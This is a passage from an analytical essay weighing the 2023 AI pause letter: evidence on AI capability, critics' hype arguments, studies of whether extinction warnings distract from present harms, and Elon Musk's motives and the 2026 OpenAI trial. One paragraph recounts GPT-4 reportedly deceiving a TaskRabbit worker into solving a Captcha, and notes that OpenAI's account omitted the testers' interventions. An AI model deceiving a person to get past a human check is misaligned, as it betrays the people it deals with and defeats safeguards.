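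Despite these results, AI can do some of Epoch AI's work. The group dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, "none met our standard" will stay true of the remaining tasks for as long as any are left. Epoch AI is also one small research organisation judging its own kind of work.

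The best AI result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% of projects completed to a professional's standard in late 2025 to 15.8% in mid-2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the record. AI still fell short of that standard on about five projects in six. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He still found parts of many tasks where it fell well behind people, but no longer because of simple errors.

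Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check each step, so a system can try many approaches and easily discard the failures. No program can check whether a chart is too cluttered or whether an experiment was worth running, and models still did badly on these kinds of task at Epoch AI. The evidence for "outsmart" is therefore strong where answers can be checked and mixed elsewhere. "Obsolete" fits a few individual tasks, such as making simple charts. Neither a proof nor an office test can settle whether AI will one day "replace us", which depends on what people allow AI systems to do as well as on how clever the systems are.

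The drafters were right to treat the question as open in 2023. Their critics could reasonably have answered that there was little evidence for the concern, but calling it empty now would be unreasonable.

### What the critics have argued since

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their newer position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed most of economic life but took decades to do it. They distinguish between better models, the products that companies build on them, and the changes that people and organisations must make before those products are useful. They think these last changes happen slowly, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to remain in control, with more and more jobs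 consisting of directing and checking AI. They also prefer making society resilient to AI's harms over restricting who can build it, so they are as far from supporting a pause as they were in 2023.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their argument about AI's abilities. In 2023 they accused the letter's drafters of depicting AI tools as "much more powerful than they really are". Their 2025 essay doesn't depend on the tools being weak, because it forecasts slow change even if models improve quickly. Hong and colleagues explain AI's modest effect on the economy in a similar way, arguing that work meeting 65% of the standard still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor still argue that GPT-4's bar exam result is very weak evidence of whether AI can practise law, and the freelance results of 2025 supported them.

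Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2023 that new abilities would come mainly from connecting models with each other and with the outside world, and no longer from making models bigger. This has held up rather well. GPT-5 needed less computing to train than its predecessor, and the Center for AI Safety attributes its recent freelance results to newer models paired with better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. But because newer models contributed to those results too, the prediction was only partly right.

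The Riemann proof is a stronger challenge to another part of their essay, where they expected few real-world intellectual tasks in which AI would go far beyond trained people, particularly people with tools of their own. Alpöge was a trained person working with a tool, so they can count the proof as a success for that combination. But if the tool supplies a crucial idea that the experts had missed, it becomes hard to distinguish a person using AI from AI outdoing people.

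Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, published *The AI Con* in May 2025. They argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a collection of different technologies, and that language models produce plausible text without understanding it. In their view, people who promise that AI will save the world and people who warn that it will destroy it are both spreading hype, since both assume that the machines are or will soon be extremely powerful. They expect AI to make jobs worse more often than it replaces workers, and they encourage readers to mock exaggerated claims.

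This is Bender's 2023 argument, extended from one letter to a whole industry, but the evidence around it has changed. In 2021 and 2023, the claim that language models do not understand their output was a good reason to expect them to fail at hard reasoning, and it is a much weaker reason now. The programs that checked the Riemann proof accepted it, and their result did not depend on whether Claude understood any mathematics. Bender and Hanna can still be right that there is no mind behind the text and that companies exaggerate, and Epoch AI's results give them plenty of examples of confident, bad work. But a person who warns in 2026 that AI can do expert mathematics is no longer repeating a company's sales pitch, because the people who certified the proof did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims.

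## Did the alarm help AI companies or hide present harms?

The hype reading's other two claims are that the alarm helped AI companies and that it hid present harms. Neither depends on how capable GPT-4 was, because even an accurate warning can advertise the thing it warns about and draw attention away from something more urgent. Both claims are about the letter's effects, which hardly anyone has tried to measure, so most of the evidence concerns warnings about AI in general.

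### How the industry received the letter

None of the leading AI companies welcomed the letter, though one might expect them to have done so if it was free advertising. Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google hardly responded at first.

On a podcast released on 31 March, the hosts asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). He replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He thought a pause could not work without governments. He did not dismiss the danger, and he saw the letter as a well-intentioned way to start a conversation. A company that would accept a joint pause but feared stopping alone would talk roughly this way, though a company that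 simply wanted to win could say the same.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said on 4 April 2023 that a pause would not "solve the challenges" and that he found it hard to see how one could work globally (Reuters, *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*, 2023). Eight weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

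Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, objected to the warning as well as the pause. He called the letter "not plausibly implementable" and considered a takeover by a superintelligent machine extremely unlikely (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time'*). He wanted people to discuss "real risks" such as chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight, and fake accounts flooding social media with one message. The letter's first question raises a concern similar to the one about fake accounts.

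The most thorough case against the pause came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who runs the computer-vision company Landing AI. Ng had already called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter, according to Fortune (2023). In April the two held an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, VentureBeat reports. Ng argued that models better than GPT-4 would help people in education and health care, so a pause would do harm. He expected AGI to take decades and saw little use in a six-month pause at the start of a fifty-year journey. AI's recent results in mathematics make that forecast look much less reliable.

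LeCun said the call smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He supported regulating products but not research, because research produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. He compared planning the safety of superhuman machines in 2023 to designing seatbelts before anyone had built a car. His distinction between research and products is hard to apply to the letter, though, because in the same conversation he described OpenAI's work on its GPT models as product development.

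However, a company can oppose a pause and still profit from the alarm. A halt would have cost Google a great deal, but Google lost nothing by having its products called "human-competitive". Executives' later actions fit this reading. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement, according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*. The statement didn't ask anyone to stop anything. But an executive who truly feared AI, and also feared his competitors, might have done the same.

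Gomez, LeCun and Ng are harder to explain under the hype reading, because they rejected the frightening description too. If talk of superintelligence helped sell all AI products, they had reason to go along with it. The best answer is that such talk mostly promotes the company with the most powerful model, and none of the three represented that company.

### From a warning to a sale

The alarm helps a company sell only if it makes readers think AI is more powerful than they did before. Customers, investors or lawmakers must then act on that belief in a way that benefits the company.

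To test whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly showed some participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform.

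A few minutes' reading of the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31, which could easily be chance given how many things the researchers tested.

But a person who thinks AI might destroy humanity doesn't necessarily think it will handle customer complaints well. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recalls the journalist Joseph Bernstein's earlier argument that alarm about disinformation on Facebook supported the company's sales pitch. Facebook's advertisers were paying for persuasion. By this reasoning, the letter's most useful line for OpenAI was the one about AI becoming competitive with people at general tasks, since an employer might pay for that ability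 but wouldn't buy a chatbot because it could escape control.

Nobody seems to have measured whether such warnings led customers to buy more. Brian Merchant's idea that managers buy out of fear of their competitors is plausible, but an optimistic advertisement could cause that fear just as easily.

Investors were excited about AI well before the letter. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2023) compared US companies by how much generative AI could affect their workers' tasks. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the more exposed companies earned returns 0.4% higher per day than the less exposed ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. The growth of AI spending after March 2023 is therefore not evidence that the letter contributed to it.

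Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for a link between news of AI risks and share returns. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and used software to sort their recurring topics into kinds of risk. Only one kind had a reliable link with returns. Companies whose shares moved most closely with news classed under misinformation earned about half a percentage point more per month than those whose shares moved least with it, after adjustment for ordinary market risks. Peaks in that news came mostly from lawmaking, such as the EU's AI Act and US executive orders, and Shen interprets the result to mean that investors care about how clear AI policy is. The study can't show whether investors reward talk of extinction, because the newspaper's coverage yielded no separate measure for failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest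 to the letter's fear of losing control.

Such a test would be hard to run on the letter alone, because Italy blocked ChatGPT two days after the letter became public and share prices that week reflect both events. Even for the ban, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues concluded in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that they could not accurately estimate how the whole market would have moved without it, so they compared more and less exposed companies.

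There is some evidence that warnings also hurt companies. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI developers use, complained in January 2026 that pessimism was "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful, according to Gizmodo. By September he was arguing that AI fears existed to generate business for cybersecurity, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports. Both claims could be true, since a scare may help firms that sell protection and hurt those that sell chips. Axios points out that Huang can sell more chips if there are fewer restrictions on AI. Nvidia also became one of the most valuable companies in the world while Huang was playing down the danger, so a company can attract money without frightening people.

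### Are the companies' warnings a sales pitch?

The suspicion has grown since 2023, mostly because AI companies now issue many of the warnings themselves. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that these warnings also appeal to investors. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on five kinds of catastrophic risk from AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. According to the magazine, calling AI the most consequential technology in history is a caution that investors also want to hear, and calling Anthropic the responsible company is a moral claim that also sets it apart from its competitors. The magazine adds that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, are too mild for someone who expects AI to destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

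The double meaning is real, but the timing is weak evidence. Investors don't usually commit $30 billion because of an essay they read in the previous two weeks, and the article makes no comparison with companies that raised money without issuing warnings. The mildness of the remedies is better evidence, though a chief executive might also propose only what he thinks lawmakers will pass.

The TaskRabbit story, which FLI used in its FAQ to defend the letter, is a stronger example. Quanta Magazine (2026) explains that OpenAI's published account of how GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a Captcha left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the letter, has told the story in nearly the same form. OpenAI's account made its model look more independent than it was, and the company's critics repeated it in alarm. This is criti-hype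 in Vinsel's sense, whether or not anyone at OpenAI planned it.

Journalists can add to the effect. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode describes a week in 2026 when news reports said Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development. He calls this "a lot of free marketing" and notes that the company's own post was mostly about software that can now build other software.

Other warnings make poor advertisements. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people took this as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's first public sale of shares, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It is hard to see how telling buyers that the company has no such plan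 would help to sell shares in "the responsible ones". If people call any alarming statement marketing, whatever it does to the company's reputation, the charge explains very little. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people wonder what the fuss is about when companies promote their current AI, but when companies warn about future AI, people ask why they are racing to build it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, give the fullest reply on the book's website. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they say that whether a warning is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real. They add that the warnings are older than the companies, and that they told Altman and Elon Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the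 danger. They argue that a reader who wants to know if AI is dangerous should study AI and ignore the press releases. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines the danger as a sceptic, questioning each step in the argument from an explosion of machine intelligence to human extinction.

Their reply shows that the companies' profits don't prove the danger is imaginary. It doesn't answer the narrower charge that the alarm helps the companies, because a company can make money from a true warning. Their strongest evidence against that charge is that executives often play the danger down. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but they say he didn't mention this threat when he testified to Congress in 2023. An article in Scientific American, however, takes his vague remark to Congress that AI could go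 "quite wrong" as an allusion to extinction.

### What extinction headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected people's ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. A positive number means people became more worried. The adjusted p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

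| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

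Six of the seven effects point away from distraction, although only one of those is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, with a p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than their title. In every group of the third experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

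These results are limited because participants rated each kind of risk separately, so they could be worried about everything at once. The first two experiments included a ranking task, which forces people to choose, but the conclusion rests on the ratings. The experiments also took place in 2024, after a year of headlines about AI and extinction. If the alarm of spring 2023 had already distracted people, it would have distracted the control group too, and showing participants five more headlines would not reveal the effect.

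Extinction may also be a weaker message than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about it have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, messages about present harms would hold the public's attention better.

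### Lawmakers, editors and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that the PNAS experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Experiments on individuals can't show how a parliament spends its time or what an editor puts on the front page. Present harms could drop off an agenda even if voters remained worried about them.

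Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, makes the strongest recent statement of this charge in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). He argues that tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives point to a much larger harm that hasn't happened yet. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what they build. He cites the 2023 letter as an early case and notes that none of the executives who signed it paused.

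Kayser-Bril's evidence concerns what officials said. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction, and within seconds she praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Later, he says, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act. He thinks the executives probably noticed the power of the story and used it, and he doesn't think they plotted this in secret.

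Kayser-Bril is right that the subject reached the top of government. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, officials were discussing it in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British summit of November 2023. But von der Leyen was repeating the extinction statement of May, which company heads had signed, not FLI's letter. The AI Act that lawmakers passed in 2024 also kept its rules on uses such as hiring and policing, and added duties for the largest models. Those duties fall on the companies that Kayser-Bril accuses of using the alarm to escape regulation.

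In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and lost jobs alongside safety tests for advanced models. The British summit supports the critics better, because it concentrated on the most advanced systems and its organisers said that other bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. But at least some lawmakers had heard the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

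Shen's figures from the *Wall Street Journal* offer evidence about editors. The share of the newspaper's articles that mention both AI and risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a sharp increase after 2022. Their topics were privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm, and critics would count nearly all of these as present harms or close to them. The figures include no separate measure of discrimination, however, which is one of the harms that critics most often say the alarm has hidden. A business newspaper may also have written little about discrimination before the letter.

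The letter's critics continued to receive funding for their work. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, whose founder Timnit Gebru had attacked the letter, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. Foundations take months to settle a grant, so the later grants may partly reflect decisions made before the letter. Other funders may have behaved differently.

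## Was Elon Musk buying time?

Elon Musk fits the catch-up reading better than any other signer. He founded an AI company in the same month as the letter, he had fallen out with the people running OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers later accused him in court of backing a pause to help his own company. The documents show fairly well what he stood to gain, but they are much weaker evidence of why he signed.

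### The break with OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. It began as a non-profit, and he gave it $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). By 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise money for computing power, but they disagreed about who should run it.

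OpenAI (2025) described this quarrel in a court filing against Musk, quoting emails from the time. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own most of the shares and control the board, and in September 2017 his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a Delaware company for that purpose. Sutskever objected that Musk had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you". Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, arguing that OpenAI would otherwise fail against Google. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that the reason was possible future conflicts with Tesla, as OPB's *Musk vs. Altman* (2026) notes.

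OpenAI wrote its account as Musk's opponent in a lawsuit, so the emails in it are better evidence than the commentary around them. The emails suggest that Musk cared a great deal about who would control advanced AI and thought it should be him.

Musk's complaints about OpenAI also began before ChatGPT. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he wrote on Twitter that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that he later testified that by late 2022 he worried Altman was trying to "steal the charity". So by the time FLI asked him to sign, he had a grievance against OpenAI, the company that a limit at GPT-4 would stop first, and he would have had it even without plans for a rival.

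### From a company filing to Grok

The main events of 2023 came in this order:

- 27 February: The Information reported that Musk had approached AI researchers about starting a laboratory to compete with ChatGPT.
- 9 March: Musk founded X.AI Corporation in Nevada. The state filing, which eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* describes, lists him as its director.
- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4.
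- 22 March: FLI put this date on the letter, which most people heard about a week later. Its list of signers gave Musk's companies as SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter.
- 14 April: The Nevada filing came to light. eNCA added that, according to Insider, Musk had bought thousands of costly processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter.
- 17 April: Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build an AI called "TruthGPT" and conceded that he was starting late.
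- 12 July: Musk announced the company publicly, as xAI.
- Early November: xAI released a test version of its first chatbot, Grok, and called it the best it could do with two months of training.

According to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*, Musk's rocket company SpaceX had absorbed xAI by spring 2026, and Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had a "very small market share".

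Some accounts reverse the order of xAI's founding and the letter. techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running report of the 2026 trial, puts the signing shortly before the incorporation. But Musk founded the company 13 days before the date on the letter and 20 days before most people heard of the letter, so he cannot have started the company because the letter failed.

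Musk's AI company was formed five days before the public release of GPT-4. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Musk "could not tolerate" OpenAI's success, and in their account he decided to build a competitor after ChatGPT and then GPT-4 came out. ChatGPT's success the previous autumn could have provoked him, but GPT-4 launched too late to be the cause.

The chip purchases are harder to interpret. They were reported in April, so Musk may have ordered the processors before he signed, after, or both. The processors were also for Twitter, which could have used them for other things, such as its advertising software. The timing of the recruiting is clearer because The Information reported it a month before the letter.

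OpenAI's lawyers exaggerated the secrecy when their filing called the incorporation "clandestine" and said Musk did not announce the company until July. The press had reported his recruiting in February and found the company in April, and he described his plans on television three days later. But in late March, FLI's list showed a carmaker, a rocket company and a social network beside his name, and no AI start-up. Musk could easily have disclosed the start-up, which readers needed to know about to allow for his conflict of interest.

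### What a pause was worth to xAI

In March 2023 Musk's company, xAI, had no model. The letter called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI was a long way from that level. It reported that Grok-1, the model behind its first chatbot, scored 73% on a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. xAI could have done all the hiring and training it did that year without breaking the pause.

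xAI first reported a better score than GPT-4's on this test with Grok-2, in August 2024, more than sixteen months after the letter became public. A six-month pause could have cut OpenAI's lead by six months at the most, and a pause starting at once would have cut nothing if Altman was telling the truth about GPT-5. A pause that lasted until governments had passed new laws would have been worth much more, and the letter left that possibility open.

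Musk therefore had an interest in a pause, though six months would have been too short for xAI to catch up with OpenAI. He may have misjudged this in March 2023, since he had no access to OpenAI's plans and founders are often too optimistic about how quickly their companies will catch up.

A pause might also have made it easier for xAI to hire researchers who had joined a leading laboratory to work on the largest models, since the laboratory could not have trained them during the pause. The letter itself cast doubt on the safety of the next product from xAI's main competitor. Nobody has measured either effect, but both could have helped xAI even if it did not catch up within six months.

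### Musk's explanations

Musk has explained his signature several times, fairly consistently. Within days of the letter's publication, he wrote on Twitter that the leading developers would not heed the warning but that at least someone had given it. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June, he said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and explained that he had wanted to recommend one "for the record". Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, adds that Musk repeated his call for strong regulation and thought a good outcome from AI was most likely, though not certain.

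In July, at an online event introducing xAI, Musk said he would press pause on advanced AI if he could. He said that since a pause did not seem realistic, xAI would try to build the technology in a good way. On 5 November, around the time of Grok's release, he wrote on X that he had signed the letter knowing it would be "futile" and had only wanted to be "on record" as recommending a pause.

If Musk expected the letter to have no effect, he cannot have been counting on it to give him six months. His June and November remarks are weak evidence that he expected it to fail, because by then everyone knew that the laboratories had carried on, and if he had hoped to delay OpenAI, he would have had every reason to deny it. His Twitter post from the first days is better evidence, because it came before anyone could be sure how the laboratories would respond. It also put no pressure on them, and someone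 who badly wanted OpenAI to stop would hardly have announced that it would not.

However, the same remarks mean that Musk risked little by signing, since he did not expect a pause. They also fit the empty-gesture reading rather well, since signers benefit from being on record. If AI later causes a disaster, Musk can point out that he asked for a pause, even though he was building the technology too.

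Musk founded his company before the letter was public, so if he started it because no pause was coming, as he said in July, he must have been acting on his expectation that nobody would pause. This is entirely possible, since many people doubted that the laboratories would stop. Musk had also argued since 2015 that the answer to dangerous AI was to build a better-run competitor, which was his reason for helping to start OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he testified in 2026 that he had wanted to make sure companies like Google did not have sole control of the technology.

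### The charge as a legal claim

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the suit in June, and sued again in federal court in August. He accused them of abandoning the charity he had helped to found. OpenAI countersued on 9 April 2025, accusing Musk and xAI of unfair competition and tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting someone else's business relationships.

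In its account of the facts, OpenAI wrote that the letter's proposed pause would in effect have held the company back "while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". In the legal claims that follow, it went further and alleged a motive, saying Musk had called for the moratorium "for purposes of stalling" OpenAI's progress and benefiting his rival company.

The second statement has little support. OpenAI made its allegations about other people "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things a party believes but does not know first-hand. It relied on the timing of the incorporation and on what Musk did to OpenAI afterwards, and it quoted no message in which he connected the letter with xAI. It also attributed the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity" to Musk, although FLI's staff had written it.

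The claim about the effect is also weaker than it looks, because Altman's Senate testimony about GPT-5 implies that a six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have delayed little. The lawyers did not mention that testimony.

Most of the filing concerns Musk's later conduct. OpenAI alleged that a few weeks after the letter, his personal lawyer demanded to see its confidential documents, citing concern for a charity Musk had supported, without disclosing that Musk was building a competitor. Two weeks after getting access, Musk criticised the company's deal with Microsoft on television. That interview was in mid-May, so he received the documents around the start of the month. Reporters had already written about X.AI by then, so OpenAI had public warning that he was becoming a competitor. Still, if OpenAI's account is right, Musk was using his old role as a donor to obtain a rival's papers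 within weeks of signing the letter. That would make the suspicion about his signature more reasonable, but it isn't direct evidence of why he signed.

Both counterclaims rest on an offer of $97.375 billion that Musk and a group of investors made for OpenAI's assets in February 2025, which the company called a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising and reorganisation. OpenAI's lawyers cited the proposed moratorium as one item in a "years-long" pattern, to persuade the judge that Musk would keep interfering unless she ordered him to stop. The counterclaims don't depend on the letter, so a court could find for OpenAI on both without deciding why Musk signed it.

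On 12 August 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to dismiss the counterclaims, finding them "sufficient", according to The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling let OpenAI try to prove its case. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025) describes the surviving allegation as an attempt to sabotage OpenAI for xAI's benefit through lawsuits, social media and the press. Swift (2025), in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, describes the surviving claims more narrowly as concerning the $97 billion offer. News reports of the verdict in the 2026 trial mention no finding on the counterclaims.

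### What the 2026 trial added

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The jury heard two of Musk's claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, and its verdict was only to advise the judge (Fortune, 2026). The letter came up briefly when OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined Musk.

Savitt asked why Musk had not disclosed his new company when he signed. According to techyes, Musk replied that the letter was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed. That does not explain the omission, because a non-binding letter works only by persuasion, and its readers have good reason to want to know that a signer is starting a competitor. His answer is a better reply to the charge that he was buying time, since a letter that could not oblige OpenAI to do anything was a weak tool for delaying it.

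According to OPB, Altman testified in May that "Mr. Musk did try to kill it", and mentioned xAI's launch and attempts to poach OpenAI's staff. Altman had been on the other side of the quarrel since 2017 and had a company to defend, so his opinion of Musk's intentions adds little to the filing. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers also argued the lawsuit was meant to undercut OpenAI and help xAI. If true, this would show that Musk was willing to use a public cause against a rival in 2024, but not that he was doing so in March 2023.

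Part of the cross-examination concerned whether Musk practises the caution he recommends. He agreed that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and, when Savitt asked whether xAI had that risk, answered "Yes". Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, he replied, "Why would it be a card?" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) points out that xAI publishes its own equivalents, called "model cards". He may have been joking, but Savitt had just asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, and he had mostly answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe.

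In the closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked the jury why Musk had not launched his own company as an open-source non-profit if he thought AGI had to be built by one. KTVU's *Live updates* quotes her answer, "He launched it as a for-profit." Musk had already told the jury that he did not object to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one. Her argument weakens his claim to be acting on a principle about charities more than it weakens his case for a pause, since someone can want every laboratory to stop and still own a for-profit one.

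The trial was a poor test of whether Musk's fear of AI was sincere, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded most discussion of AI's dangers. Stuart Russell, who had advised FLI on the letter's wording and signed it, was Musk's expert witness. The judge ruled that he could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event, and told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety of AI". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, protested that the risk was real, she replied that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology", according to The Mendocino Voice. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* reports that Russell therefore spoke more generally about the tension between pursuing AGI and safety.

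*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to Musk, and the jury was not asked about the letter or his reasons for founding xAI. The verdict is therefore not evidence that Musk signed the letter to gain time or that he signed it out of fear.

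### Musk's money and the letter's wording

A stronger version of the charge is that Musk secretly wrote the letter, or at least sponsored it. The idea spread partly because news outlets tied FLI to him. eNCA, for instance, called the group "the Musk-funded Future of Life Institute" in its report on the Nevada filing.

In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial, a huge sum for an organisation less than a year old, and he later became one of its outside advisers. But Vitalik Buterin's donation in 2021 transformed FLI's finances. Politico valued it at about $665 million, more than 60 times Musk's pledge. Buterin gave cryptocurrency, and selling so much of it at once would probably have brought in less than the quoted price. Even a tenth of that value would have been more than six times Musk's pledge.

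Reuters still calls the Musk Foundation a major donor to FLI, which is fair for FLI's whole history. But FLI almost certainly did not need Musk's money in March 2023, because it had Buterin's gift, and that matters more for judging the letter. FLI could still have done an old supporter a favour, but that claim would need evidence.

There is no good evidence that Musk shaped the text. FLI says its staff wrote the letter and that he first heard of it when they asked him to sign. FLI has an obvious reason to say so, but Musk's opponents have not contradicted it. OpenAI's lawyers, who had a strong incentive to accuse him of commissioning the letter, wrote only that he had "noisily supported" a moratorium.

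In summer 2025, outside experts gave xAI a D and OpenAI a C for their safety practices in FLI's AI Safety Index. An organisation protecting Musk's business would have been unlikely to publish those grades, though they came more than two years after the letter, and FLI's relationship with Musk may have cooled by then.

Musk's name put FLI's letter in headlines around the world, but it also gave critics their easiest reason to dismiss it.

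### Fear, rivalry and control

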